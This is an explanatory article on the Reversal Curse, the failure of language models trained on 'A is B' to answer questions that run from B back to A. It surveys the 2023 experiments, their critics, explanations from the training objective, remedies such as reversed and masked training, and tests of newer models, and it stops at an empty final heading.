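# The Reversal Curse: why language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"

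## What did the 2023 paper test, and what did it find?

The Reversal Curse is a failure of generalization in large language models. Learning "A is B" in training does not enable a model to answer a question that gives B and asks for A. For example, a model trained on texts stating that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* (both invented) may correctly answer who Uriah Hawthorne is but fail to name the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*.

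The models are auto-regressive, meaning they learn by predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the tokens that actually came next more likely. Developers first do this on an enormous body of text, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of texts, and researchers often use it to add new facts. Both stages store facts in the weights. The Reversal Curse concerns only facts learned in training, not facts given in context, which means in the text the model is currently processing, such as the user's question.

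The name and the main experiments come from *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023). Lukas Berglund designed and ran the first two of its three experiments, and Owain Evans managed the project. Their co-authors were Meg Tong, Tomasz Korbak, Max Kaufmann, Asa Cooper Stickland and Mikita Balesni. Balesni and Stickland had noticed the effect during the group's previous project, on situational awareness. SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, supported the work throughout, and the foundation Open Philanthropy partly funded it. The paper appeared online in September 2023 and at a leading machine learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), in 2024.

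### Experiment 1: invented celebrities

The main experiment used invented facts, because outsiders cannot check in which order a model's training texts stated real ones. Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", with each description meant to fit only one person. They randomly sorted the pairs into three subsets of 30. In one subset the name always came before the description, in another the description always came first, and in the third each fact appeared in both orders, in separate documents. They never tested the model on the third subset, but included it so that the model could learn that facts of this kind can be stated in either order. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order, which made 3,600 short documents in all.

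The authors fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, on these documents and then questioned it in wordings that they had kept out of training, ten for each fact. A forward question gives the item that came first in training and asks for the second. A reverse question does the opposite. An answer counted only if it matched exactly. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows:

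| Order in training | Forward question | Reverse question |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is partly due to the marking, since a name is easier for a model to reproduce word for word than a whole description. The reverse scores are lower than the 3.3% expected from picking at random among the 30 names in the subset.

Exact matching could miss a faint link from description to name, because the score would still be zero if the link were too weak to beat other answers. The researchers therefore also compared the probabilities of correct and random names. For each name-first fact, they gave the model ten prompts containing the description and recorded the log-probability of the correct name and of a wrong name drawn at random. A log-probability is the logarithm of a probability, so a number nearer zero means a more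 likely name. Even a faint link should make the correct name more likely on average. In one run of the largest model, the averages were −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for the random one, both roughly 3 chances in 100,000.

Across the twelve runs, three for each of four model sizes, two statistical tests found no significant difference between the likelihood of the correct name and that of a random one. In eleven runs, the correct name was slightly less likely. This is stronger evidence than the zeros in the table, which show only that the models did not produce the correct name. It suggests that they had not learned even a weak association.

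Berglund and colleagues tried to remove the effect by varying the learning rate and batch size, and they repeated the experiment on Llama-1, a family of models from Meta. They also built a larger dataset of 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per subset and 100 paraphrases of each fact. On this dataset, the smallest GPT-3 model answered 99.9% of forward questions and 0.0% of reverse questions correctly for description-first facts. Prompt tuning, which trains only a short prefix to the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged, did no better. Berglund and colleagues conceded that a setup they had not tried might work, and later researchers found changes to training that help.

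The same models could reverse a fact when it appeared in the prompt after three worked examples of the task. Every size of GPT-3 except the smallest was right 100% of the time. The smallest, with 350 million parameters, scored 100% in one direction and 96.67% in the other.

### Experiment 2: real parents and children

"The Reversal Curse" also tested whether the effect appears in facts that a model learned in ordinary training, using the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. When asked for each celebrity's mother and father, GPT-4 named the parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent's name and asked for a child, it succeeded on 33% of those pairs. In the best-known example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

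The 79% and the 33% are shares of different sets of questions, though readers often compare them as two scores on one test. The 79% is a share of all the questions about parents. The 33% is a share of the 1,573 pairs for which GPT-4 had answered the forward question correctly, so its forward score on those pairs is 100% by construction. This selection favours the forward direction. If the test had started from the parents and kept only those whose child GPT-4 could name, only the forward questions could have been answered wrongly.

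The marking of the reverse questions, however, was generous. A parent may have several children, and GPT-4 could correctly name a sibling of the celebrity, so the researchers asked each question ten times and counted a success if the celebrity's name came up at least once. They also report a figure of 28%, presumably an average over the ten tries, which is how they scored GPT-3.5. In their online post *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, they added that other prompts can sometimes get GPT-4 to answer the Tom Cruise question correctly. They expected it to fail more reliably on less famous people whose surname differs from the parent's, such as the actor Gabriel Macht.

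Another possible explanation is that OpenAI trained GPT-4 to avoid giving out information about private individuals, and an obscure mother is more of a private individual than her famous son. "The Reversal Curse" therefore also tested Llama-1 base models, which had only been pretrained and so had no such training. They too did much better at naming the parent than the child, which answers this objection. The experiment is still indirect, as the paper acknowledges, because nobody outside the companies knows how often the training texts put the parent first. The paper's hypothesis is that they seldom do, and that the model cannot make up for this from the many texts that put the celebrity first.

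### Experiment 3: reversed instructions

The last experiment trained Llama-1 models on instructions for answering particular questions, rather than on facts. Some models saw instructions that gave the question before the answer, while others saw the answer first. The training texts also included worked examples for some of the questions, to show that the instructions should be followed. The experiment then tested the models on the remaining questions. Models that had seen the question first answered more than 80% correctly, compared with less than 7% for those that had seen the answer first.

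Even the 7% accuracy doesn't show partial success, because a model can beat pure chance by choosing an answer from its training data that fits the question's topic. Over longer training of 20 passes through the data, with five runs for each model size, accuracy varied between 0% and 7% and never settled at a higher level.

### Independent evidence

Experiments 1 and 3 both rely on fine-tuning. A reader of the post on the forum LessWrong objected that Experiment 1 might show the limits of fine-tuning more than those of the model. At about the same time, two other groups had found much the same thing without fine-tuning new facts into a finished model.

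Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, worked with pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates, without retraining the model, how much the probability of a given output would change if a given text were added to the training data. The group noticed that the texts with the most influence on the answer "George Washington" mentioned the first President before Washington. To test this, they invented a country, Astrobia, and its first President, Zorald Pfaff. Sentences that put the office before the name had a strong influence on the model's completing "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with the right name, even when the wording varied. Sentences that began with the name had much less influence. When the group deleted the office from these name-first sentences, their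 influence stayed the same, so the little they had came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" alone. This agrees well with the log-probabilities in Experiment 1.

The pattern also held for translation. For a prompt asking the model to translate English into Mandarin, one training text had an influence of 0.116 with the English first and 0.030 with the Mandarin first. A text entirely in Mandarin had an influence of 0.020. Grosse and colleagues warned that their method measures the effect of small changes around the final weights. A full training run might still teach a model to generalize across word order in a way the method misses.

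Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography opened with the person's name. They then trained the models to answer reverse questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. In the easiest version, the question gave the birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work, and asked only for a first name. Accuracy was near zero, even when they mixed the questions into training from the start, and even when they used 50 times as many people and models five and a half times as large. Accuracy rose only when the biographies put some of the details before the name, in which case the question no longer reversed the training order. This is the cleanest evidence of the three because the experimenters controlled all of the models' training text.

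Allen-Zhu and Li also tried GPT-4 on well-known texts. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. The gap was narrower for material from Wikipedia, at 99% forward and 42% in reverse, according to their later conference slides. People would struggle with the Austen task too, and psychologists have long known that recall is harder backward than forward. But Berglund and colleagues knew of no case in people as stark as their own results, where nothing carried over to the other order.

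### Was it the training format?

In *Is the Reversal Curse Real?* (November 2023), Mayne challenged the finding and blamed the format of the fine-tuning data. OpenAI's fine-tuning service split each training text into a prompt and a completion. In the original paper's training files, the name could be in the prompt and the description in the completion. If the service trains a model only on completions, the model gets no practice producing the name, so its later failure to do so would be unsurprising. Mayne left the prompt empty, put the whole sentence in the completion, and reported better results using facts about a made-up book attributed to Tom Cruise.

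Berglund and colleagues gave two answers. First, they state in an appendix that they had trained on the whole text, so errors in predicting the prompt counted in training along with errors in predicting the completion. Second, a test with a single name is not enough to show a reversal, because training on many sentences about Tom Cruise may simply make "Tom Cruise" a more likely output after any prompt. Mayne would have had to show that the name becomes more likely after the right description than after a wrong one. One reader who followed the exchange also noted that the method seemed to work for Tom Cruise but not for Uriah Hawthorne.

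The 2023 paper's argument is the stronger one here. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies support it, since their models learned facts from running text that wasn't divided into prompt and completion. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) still treats the Reversal Curse as a real failure of auto-regressive models and compares ways to mitigate it.

### Was it a failure of logic?

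Other critics accepted the results but disputed the paper's description of them. Its first abstract described a "basic failure of logical deduction", because "B is A" follows from "A is B". In English, it often doesn't. A commenter on Language Log's *The Reversal Curse* (2023) gave the example "Socrates is a man", which places Socrates in a group and can't be reversed, and a LessWrong reader gave "the apple is red". A model that reversed every sentence containing "is" would make many mistakes, so one could defend the failure as proper caution.

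This objection is weak against Experiment 1. "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" describes one person, and, as another Language Log commenter observed, the definite article is a strong clue that the sentence states an identity. The log-probability test also requires much less than a logical inference. "A is the mother of B" is not reversible, but someone who has read it should think of A a little sooner when B comes up. The authors replied to their critics that, whatever "is" means in a given sentence, the sentence shows that A and B are related, and the models did not form even that association in the reverse direction.

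This point is stronger as an objection to the word "logical". A reader has to know something about composers or chancellors to see that a description picks out one person, and may still get it wrong. The first abstract used Olaf Scholz, "the ninth Chancellor of Germany", as its example, but a Language Log commenter pointed out that the ninth chancellor counting from 1871 was Friedrich Ebert. The in-context results also support the objection, since models that reverse a fact almost perfectly when it is in the prompt can make the inference. In October 2023, the blog post *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* hypothesized that the trouble lies in how models look up knowledge rather than in their ability to reason.

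Berglund and colleagues had hedged from the start. In their original introduction, they called the link to logical deduction a simplification, because a model learns to predict what people write rather than what is true. They also mentioned that GPT-4 can reverse a fact in its prompt. The strong phrase was still in the abstract of the version for a NeurIPS workshop in late 2023, but they removed it from the final abstract, published at ICLR. They replaced the Scholz example with Valentina Tereshkova, the first woman in space, and added that models can deduce the reverse when "A is B" appears in context. They still claim that auto-regressive models do not generalize a pattern in text to new facts, namely that "B is A" is more likely to occur where "A is B" occurs.

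## Why does it happen, and which changes to training remove it?

### The training objective

The main cause of the Reversal Curse appears to be the training objective, meaning the quantity that training increases. For an auto-regressive model, this is the log-probability of each token given the tokens before it. For a text of the form "A is B", it comes to roughly

log P(A) + log P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability of B when A comes before it. There is no term for P(A | B), the probability of A when B comes first.

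When a model trains on the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", it predicts each word from the words before it. The name comes first, so training makes "Uriah Hawthorne" a more likely way to begin a text and makes *Abyssal Melodies* more likely after that name. The model never predicts the name from the title, which is what answering "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" requires. This fits the log-probability test in Experiment 1, where the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the same training data.

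In a sense, the model has the information needed to name the composer. Suppose it has learned 30 such sentences perfectly and each of the 30 names is equally likely to begin a text. P(A) is then 1/30 for every name, and the probability that *Abyssal Melodies* follows is 1 for Hawthorne and 0 for the others. The product is 1/30 for Hawthorne and 0 for everyone else, which identifies the composer by Bayes' rule. But a model that writes from left to right doesn't go through the names and compare them. It needs P(A | B) directly, and training on this sentence doesn't raise that probability.

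Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, tested this explanation by changing the training objective while keeping the model and the facts the same. They fine-tuned GLM models on the name-first facts from Experiment 1, using either next-token prediction or blank infilling. In blank infilling, the model fills in a hidden stretch of text using the words on both sides. With next-token prediction, the 2-billion-parameter version answered 69.3% of forward questions and 0% of reverse questions correctly. With blank infilling, it answered 72.0% of forward questions and 88.0% of reverse questions correctly. The 10-billion-parameter version's reverse score rose from 0% to 74.0%. The forward scores suggest that both objectives taught the facts about equally well, so the objective accounts for the difference in reverse scores.

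### A look-up table with one-way entries

*The Reversal Curse* briefly sketches a possible explanation. Training on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A to include information about B. It would make sense to change the representation of B too, in case the model later has to predict A from B. But the paper describes the update as "myopic" because it depends only on how the model predicts B from A.

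Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of neural networks, gave a more concrete account in September 2023. He compared a learned fact to an entry in a look-up table. In his example, the model first combines the tokens "Tom" and "Cruise", then a neuron responds to this combination and makes "Mary", "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" more likely as the next words. Recognising a name in the input and producing it in the output are different tasks, so the model would need a second entry to get from Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Tom Cruise.

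Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, expressed this idea mathematically. Their simplest model is a table, Θ, with a row for each input token and a column for each output token. The entry Θ(A, B) is the score that the model gives B after A. Training on "A B" raises Θ(A, B) and lowers the other entries in A's row. It doesn't change B's row, which contains Θ(B, A), the entry needed for the reverse question.

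They then proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the design used in current language models. As training continues, the probability of the correct answer approaches 1 in the trained direction. In the reverse direction it never exceeds 1/M, where M is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so the model does no better than a random guess. This holds even though the training data include other pairs in both orders, from which the model could have learned that the two relations are inverses.

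The proof assumes that each name is a single token and that the weights start at zero. To test whether the result held in a deeper network, the group trained a 24-layer model on 200 pairs, 140 of them in both orders and 60 in only one. The model learned its training data almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on the missing direction of the 60 pairs, and the corresponding weights stayed near zero.

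A training objective could treat both directions alike, but Zhu, Huang and colleagues warn that a model trained this way on "John is tall" might also learn "tall is John".

### Word order or the meaning of relations?

Another possible explanation is that the models don't understand inverse relations, such as "father of" and "son of". Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* by training small models from scratch on artificial texts about families. The models saw many relationships stated both ways, but they saw the test facts in only one direction, for example "A is the father of B".

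A model trained on "A is the father of B" must know that "son" is the inverse of "father" to answer "Who is the son of A?", but the question still gives A and asks for B, as in training. In the best conditions, the models answered more than 95% of such questions correctly. Accuracy peaked at about 50% on questions like "Who is the father of B?", which keep the relation from the training text but reverse the order. For facts about people's jobs, which the training texts stated in both orders, forward and reverse scores were nearly identical.

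This is good evidence that word order is the main problem, although it comes from small models and text built from templates. The researchers also continued training an existing model, GPT-2, but did not measure its gap between forward and reverse questions.

The form of the question also matters. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities and tested them with open and multiple-choice questions. When the training facts put the name before the description, the models could produce the name from the description 0.3% to 3.9% of the time. They chose the right name from four options 65% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

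Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the models understand that A and B are equivalent. A more modest interpretation is that the options turn a reverse question into a forward one. The model can start from each listed name and check whether the description fits, much as in the calculation with 30 names above. The weights contain the fact, but the model fails to retrieve it when the question is open-ended.

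The results for description-first facts support this reading. The models could produce the name from the description 85% to 94% of the time, but they did little better than chance when the same question came with four options. The researchers then asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. The facts they wrote usually began with a name, even when the question had given a description. After description-first training, starting from a name doesn't help the models recall the description. One model wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed *Abyssal Melodies* and chose him, although its training text gave Uriah Hawthorne as the composer.

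### Training on reversed text

If a model is never trained to predict A after B, an obvious remedy is to add text in which B comes first. Writing out every fact both ways would take a lot of work, and many facts appear only once or twice on the whole internet. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) therefore reversed the texts automatically and trained models on both versions.

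Reversing the order of every word doesn't work well, because the model learns to write names backwards, as in "Hawthorne Uriah". The group therefore used software to detect names and kept the words within each name in their usual order. "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" becomes "*Abyssal Melodies* composed Uriah Hawthorne". The syntax distinguishes the reversed text from normal English, and the model processes it rather like a second language. In another version, they cut the text into random segments of up to 25 tokens and reversed the order of the segments, which needs no name detector.

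They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on invented celebrities and obtained these scores on reverse questions:

| Fine-tuning data | Name first in training | Description first in training |
|---|---|---|
| Normal text only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Plus reversed text, names intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Plus reversed text, random segments | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Keeping names intact helps the model produce names but not descriptions, since the method still scrambles the words of a description. Using random segments can preserve both. On the biographies from *Physics of Language Models*, a model trained with names kept intact recalled a person's full name 99.0% of the time when given all six details about them, but 0.0% of the time when given only the birth date.

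Golovneva and colleagues also tried reversed text in pretraining, with models of 1.4 billion parameters. When asked to name a celebrity from a parent, a normally trained model gave the right answer at least once in ten tries for 3.9% of the questions. A model trained partly on reversed text, mostly reversed word by word, did so for 10.4%. Both models processed 2 trillion tokens, but half of the second model's were reversed copies, which slightly lowered its average score on standard benchmarks, to 47.6% from 49.4% for normal training. A model trained with random-segment reversal averaged 48.8% on the benchmarks, but its score on the parent questions was only 6.6%.

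Another way to change the data is to use the model's ability to reverse facts in context. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) put training facts in a prompt, collected the conclusions that a model drew from them, and added these to the fine-tuning data. According to *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, changes to the data can work, but they may distort the statistics of the language or require people to write paraphrases.

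### Masked and diffusion training

Masked training hides random tokens and has the model predict them from the text on both sides, without changing the text's order. Any token can be hidden, so training on "A is B" sometimes requires the model to predict A when it can see B. Masked diffusion models use this method to generate text, starting with every token hidden and filling them in over several steps.

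Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, tested their 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, LLaDA, on 496 pairs of consecutive lines from famous Chinese poems. It produced the next line 48.8% of the time and the previous line 42.4% of the time, while GPT-4o, an auto-regressive model, scored 82.7% and 34.3%. LLaDA's gap is small partly because its forward score is low, but it beat GPT-4o in reverse with much less training data and computing power, and without any special preparation for reversal.

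*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual explanation of why masking helps is incomplete. When training hides A in "A is B", the model learns to predict A from a B to its right. In the reverse question, B is to the left of the missing A, and training on one order doesn't necessarily help with the other.

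Their answer is that the two arrangements share weights. In a one-layer model, B contributes α × Y to the score for A. The factor Y measures how strongly B suggests A, regardless of their positions. The factor α is the attention from the hidden position to B, which does depend on position. Training the model to predict a hidden A from B raises Y, and the model can then use the higher Y in either arrangement, provided that the attention to B is still high enough.

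Jeon and colleagues prove that attention in the two arrangements is positively correlated on average. Their proof covers the relative position encodings that most current models use, but for the most common one they rely on a statistical assumption that they call an idealization. They also report that LLaDA and Dream, another large diffusion model, show patterns consistent with the theory.

Masked training does not remove every failure. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) distinguishes what a model's architecture can represent from what a particular question can retrieve. When researchers edit a fact in a diffusion model using only one side of the statement, a question that starts from the other side may still fail to retrieve it. The paper therefore proposes a method that makes the edit from both sides.

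### The identity bridge

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added training statements that link a person to themselves and so seem to contain no information. This idea comes from earlier work on multi-step reasoning. They kept next-token prediction and did not reverse any text.

The mathematical argument concerns which of many possible solutions training settles on. In the simplified transformer they studied, training favours weight matrices with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values and a rough measure of its complexity. A miniature example shows how this can help. Let the columns stand for the given name and the rows for the predicted name, in the order A, B. The forward fact requires a 1 in the lower left, and x is the weight for the reverse fact:

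| Training data | Weight matrix | Nuclear norm | Smallest when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward fact only | (0, x; 1, 0) | 1 + \|x\| | x = 0 |
| Forward fact and identity statements | (1, x; 1, 1) | √(5 − 2x + x²), for x up to 1 | x = 1 |

When the training data contains only the forward fact, the simplest matrix that fits it leaves the reverse weight at zero. Identity statements add the two 1s on the diagonal, and the simplest matrix then also includes the reverse fact.

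In a real language model, the wording mattered a great deal. The group fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 randomly matched couples. Adding statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help. When the group instead added "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", and repeated the fact that Alice's husband is Bob six times, the model correctly answered about 50% of questions such as "The wife of Bob is?", compared with almost none after training on the forward facts alone.

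The method is fragile, with accuracy close to 100% when each name was a one-token number but only 10% for names of three tokens. The model also tended to learn the shortcut of repeating the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob. The successful wording never states that Bob's wife is Alice, but it does train the model to predict "Alice" after a phrase that refers to Bob, which is close to the practice the model was missing.

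### Does a remedy solve the problem or side-step it?

In the online discussion of the 2023 paper, the writer Gwern Branwen asked why the experiments hadn't simply reversed the text during pretraining. Gwern argued that neural networks don't have to predict only the next token. Nanda also expected reversing the text to work, but thought it would sidestep the problem because it amounted to adding "B is A" to the data. For him, the interesting finding was that training on "A is B" doesn't generalize to "B is A". Gwern replied that falling short of an ideal standard of logic is not much of a flaw unless it makes a model worse at something that matters.

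In April 2026, *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, by Julian Coda-Forno, Jane Wang and Arslan Chaudhry, examined what masked training changes inside a model. It compared BERT-Large, an older model built for masked training, with Gemma-3 4B, an auto-regressive model from Google. To give Gemma masked training, the researchers took each passage, put a copy with some words hidden in front of it, and trained the model to predict the complete passage. With masked training, BERT-Large correctly answered 86.4% of reverse questions about the fictional celebrities and Gemma answered 45.0%, while accuracy with ordinary next-token training stayed near zero. The two models differ in size and design, so the gap between them is weak evidence about which form of masking is better.

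The researchers then repeated the training but never hid the source, which is the name the reverse question asks for, though they could still hide the relation and the other half of the fact. Reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets they tested this way. The models had to practise predicting the source itself, because seeing text on both sides was not enough.

They also compared the models' internal states for a fact and its reverse. The two states remained far apart, though they should have been close together if masked training had produced a single representation of the fact. A simple classifier also failed to find a consistent step from a fact to its reverse that distinguished such pairs from other pairs of facts. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries. The comparison of distances used only 20 facts, and the classifier could detect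 only linear patterns, so a more complicated link remains possible.

This agrees with Nanda's look-up table and does not contradict the theory of Jeon and colleagues. Their two arrangements share the weight from B to A, which is separate from the weight from A to B. Masked training fills in the table's B-to-A entry.

Gwern was right that the failure comes from a choice of training method and that other methods can remove much of it. Masking also has the practical advantage of working on ordinary text, so nobody has to write the reversed facts. But the evidence so far favours Nanda's view of what the models learn. The models answer the reverse question because they were trained to predict A from B, and there is little sign that they infer the answer from having learned to predict B from A.

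## Do newer models still fail on reversed questions?

### The Tom Cruise question

A current chatbot can probably name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, but this is weak evidence that it can reverse facts, because the 2023 paper made the question famous. According to *Exercise*, a page from a Zero To Mastery online course, people discussing the paper wrote the reversed fact in many places on the internet, and later models learned from those pages. A model trained on the statement that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise can answer without reversing anything. The course gives no measurements to support this explanation, but it fits the finding that training on text in the reverse order removes the failure.

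The example was also flawed from the start because Tom Cruise's mother goes by several names. In the online discussion, the paper's authors conceded that it was a poor choice, though they thought most of their other examples worked.

They also posted instructions for a better test, with a list of lesser-known celebrities whose surnames differ from their parents'. The tester first asks who a celebrity's mother or father is, to check that the model knows the fact, then starts a separate conversation, gives the parent's name and asks for the child. The child's name must not appear in the second conversation, because models can reverse a fact that appears in their context. For the same reason, anyone running the test today should turn off web search. As in the experiment that gave GPT-4 its 33%, the selection of facts favours the forward direction.

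### Wikipedia facts in both directions

In a much larger test published in February 2026, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues questioned 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The models ranged from a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

For each fact, the forward question gives the item that comes first in the Wikipedia passage and asks for the later one. For example, one passage states that three former members of the group Friends Again formed the band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The forward question asks which bassist formed Love and Money with them, and the reverse question asks which band Paterson formed with them.

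A language model wrote the questions, and the researchers used web searches to discard any that had more than one correct answer. Some reverse questions needed an extra detail to narrow them to one answer. For example, many films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the question about *There's Still Tomorrow* also names its director, Paola Cortellesi. The model being tested can then also use her name to recall the title, which could make the gap between the two directions look smaller.

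The study separates encoding from recall. To test encoding, the researchers gave a model the Wikipedia passage, stopping just before the second item appears. The model had eight tries at completing the sentence and eight at answering a question about the missing item. The researchers counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either task were correct. To test recall, they asked for the fact without the passage, using two wordings in each direction, and required a majority of correct answers for both wordings.

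GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. GPT-5 recalled the following shares of the facts it had encoded:

| GPT-5 | Forward questions | Reverse questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | 82.9% | 74% | 9 points |
| With thinking | about 95% | about 93% | 2 points |

When answering without thinking, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on forward ones. The exception was Gemini-2.5-Flash. Thinking narrowed the gap in nine models, but not in Gemini-2.5-Flash or several of the Gemma 3 models.

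The 9-point gap is the difference between the share of facts recalled only forward and the share recalled only in reverse. The study's other figures imply that, without thinking, GPT-5 recalled about 65% of its encoded facts in both directions, roughly 18% only forward and 9% only in reverse. Nothing like this last group appeared in the 2023 experiments, where the researchers controlled the order.

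Keeping only encoded facts could favour forward questions, because forward questions have the same answers as the encoding test. Calderon and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on all the facts, and reverse questions were still substantially harder. The difference also remained when they compared only questions with the same type of answer, such as a person or a place.

The disadvantage disappeared when the questions were multiple-choice with four options. Nine models did better on reversed questions than on forward ones, and the other four did about equally well on both.

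*PROOF* (September 2026) reports fairly small gaps between forward and reversed questions in open-weight models, which anyone can download. Twelve models did better on forward questions by a statistically significant margin. Ministral-8B had the largest gap, 7.15 points. Granite-3.3-8B did 6.92 points better on reversed questions. Qwen3.6-27B, which had the best overall score, did 0.94 points better on forward questions, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.97 to 3.93, so it may have no gap.

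No one appears to have published reversed-question tests of the leading models released since mid-2026. The newest models tested are Qwen3.6-27B and, among those without public weights, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. *Distilling Directional Verification* (October 2026) still describes the Reversal Curse as a limit on models' ability to use facts they have learned.

### Is it a failure of recall?

Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the association in both directions and that the Reversal Curse is a failure to recall it. They argue that a model with no link from the second item to the first should do badly in any question format, yet the models answered reverse multiple-choice questions without difficulty.

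This argument has the same weakness as the multiple-choice results from 2024, because a model given Love and Money among the options can start from the band and check whether Bobby Paterson was its bassist.

The encoding test does not show whether a model stored the reverse fact either, because it only tests the forward direction, from Love and Money to Bobby Paterson. A model that stored facts as one-way entries in a look-up table would pass this test and fail the reverse question. The study would then record a recall failure, even though the model had never stored the reverse entry.

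The order of these facts in the training texts is also unknown, as with the celebrities' parents. Wikipedia's article on Love and Money puts the band first, but an interview with Paterson might put him first. GPT-5 may have answered many of the reverse questions correctly because it had seen those facts in both orders. Variation in order would also explain why it recalled some facts only in reverse.

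The results for rare facts may have a similar explanation. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed pages. The study treats this gap as another recall problem, but people also write about popular subjects in more ways, so a model is more likely to have seen those facts in both orders.

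A small gap on Wikipedia facts is therefore weak evidence that newer models have learned to reverse what they read. Experiments that control the order in which facts are stated still reproduce the reversal curse. Gemma-3 4B, one of the 13 models, scored near zero on reverse questions after ordinary fine-tuning on new facts.

Larger Gemma 3 models encoded more facts and recalled a larger share of them without thinking, so the study's claim about model size also needs qualifying. Nitay Calderon told VentureBeat that larger models and more data don't help if a model has already encoded the facts, as Dickson (2026) reported in *GPT-5, Gemini-3 recall lost facts via reasoning*. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that the model failed to encode fell from 85% to 23%, and recall without thinking rose from about 6% to 47% of encoded facts. Recall failures also became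 more common, but these can only occur on encoded facts, and the largest model had encoded over five times as many.

### Retrieving a fact in a new wording

There is good evidence that a model can store a fact and be unable to retrieve it, although it comes from an experiment on wording. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. They trained one copy on five wordings of each fact, including a question and an instruction, and the other only on statements. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y."

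Both copies completed that sentence correctly more than 99% of the time. The researchers then tried the prompt "- Capital of X:", which was not in either copy's training data. The copy trained with five wordings gave the right capital 97.7% of the time. The other copy never did, even after four times as much training on the new facts.

The second copy had nevertheless stored the capitals. The researchers recorded its internal state just before it completed "The capital of X is" and inserted that state while the model processed the failing prompt, which raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. A state recorded for a different country worked almost as well, at 95.1%, so the inserted state could not simply have contained the answer.

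Jang and colleagues did not test the Reversal Curse, because all their questions, including those about currencies, populations, founders and birth years, ran in the same direction as the training statements. The model had therefore been trained to produce each answer from the cue in the question. Their result shows that a wrong answer doesn't prove a fact is missing, but it doesn't show that a model trained on "A is B" has stored what it needs to recall A when given B.

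Comparing their experiment with earlier ones suggests that the model hasn't stored the reverse link. A little practice with other facts greatly reduced the wording problem. When the researchers wrote 1% of the new facts in the five wordings, accuracy on the remaining facts rose from 0% to 12.2% with the list prompt and from 2.4% to 50.8% with "The capital of X:". Practice helped even when it used the wrong capitals or was about currencies. By contrast, training on some facts in both orders didn't help with the others in the 2023 celebrity experiment or in the 24-layer model described earlier. If models had stored the reverse link and only needed to learn how to use it, such practice would probably have helped.

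The wording problem is probably milder in large models, which have seen many kinds of question. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60.3% on the list prompt without the extra practice. Calderon and colleagues found a difference between directions but no significant difference between their two wordings in any of 104 comparisons, so unfamiliar wording is unlikely to explain the gap between directions.

### How thinking helps

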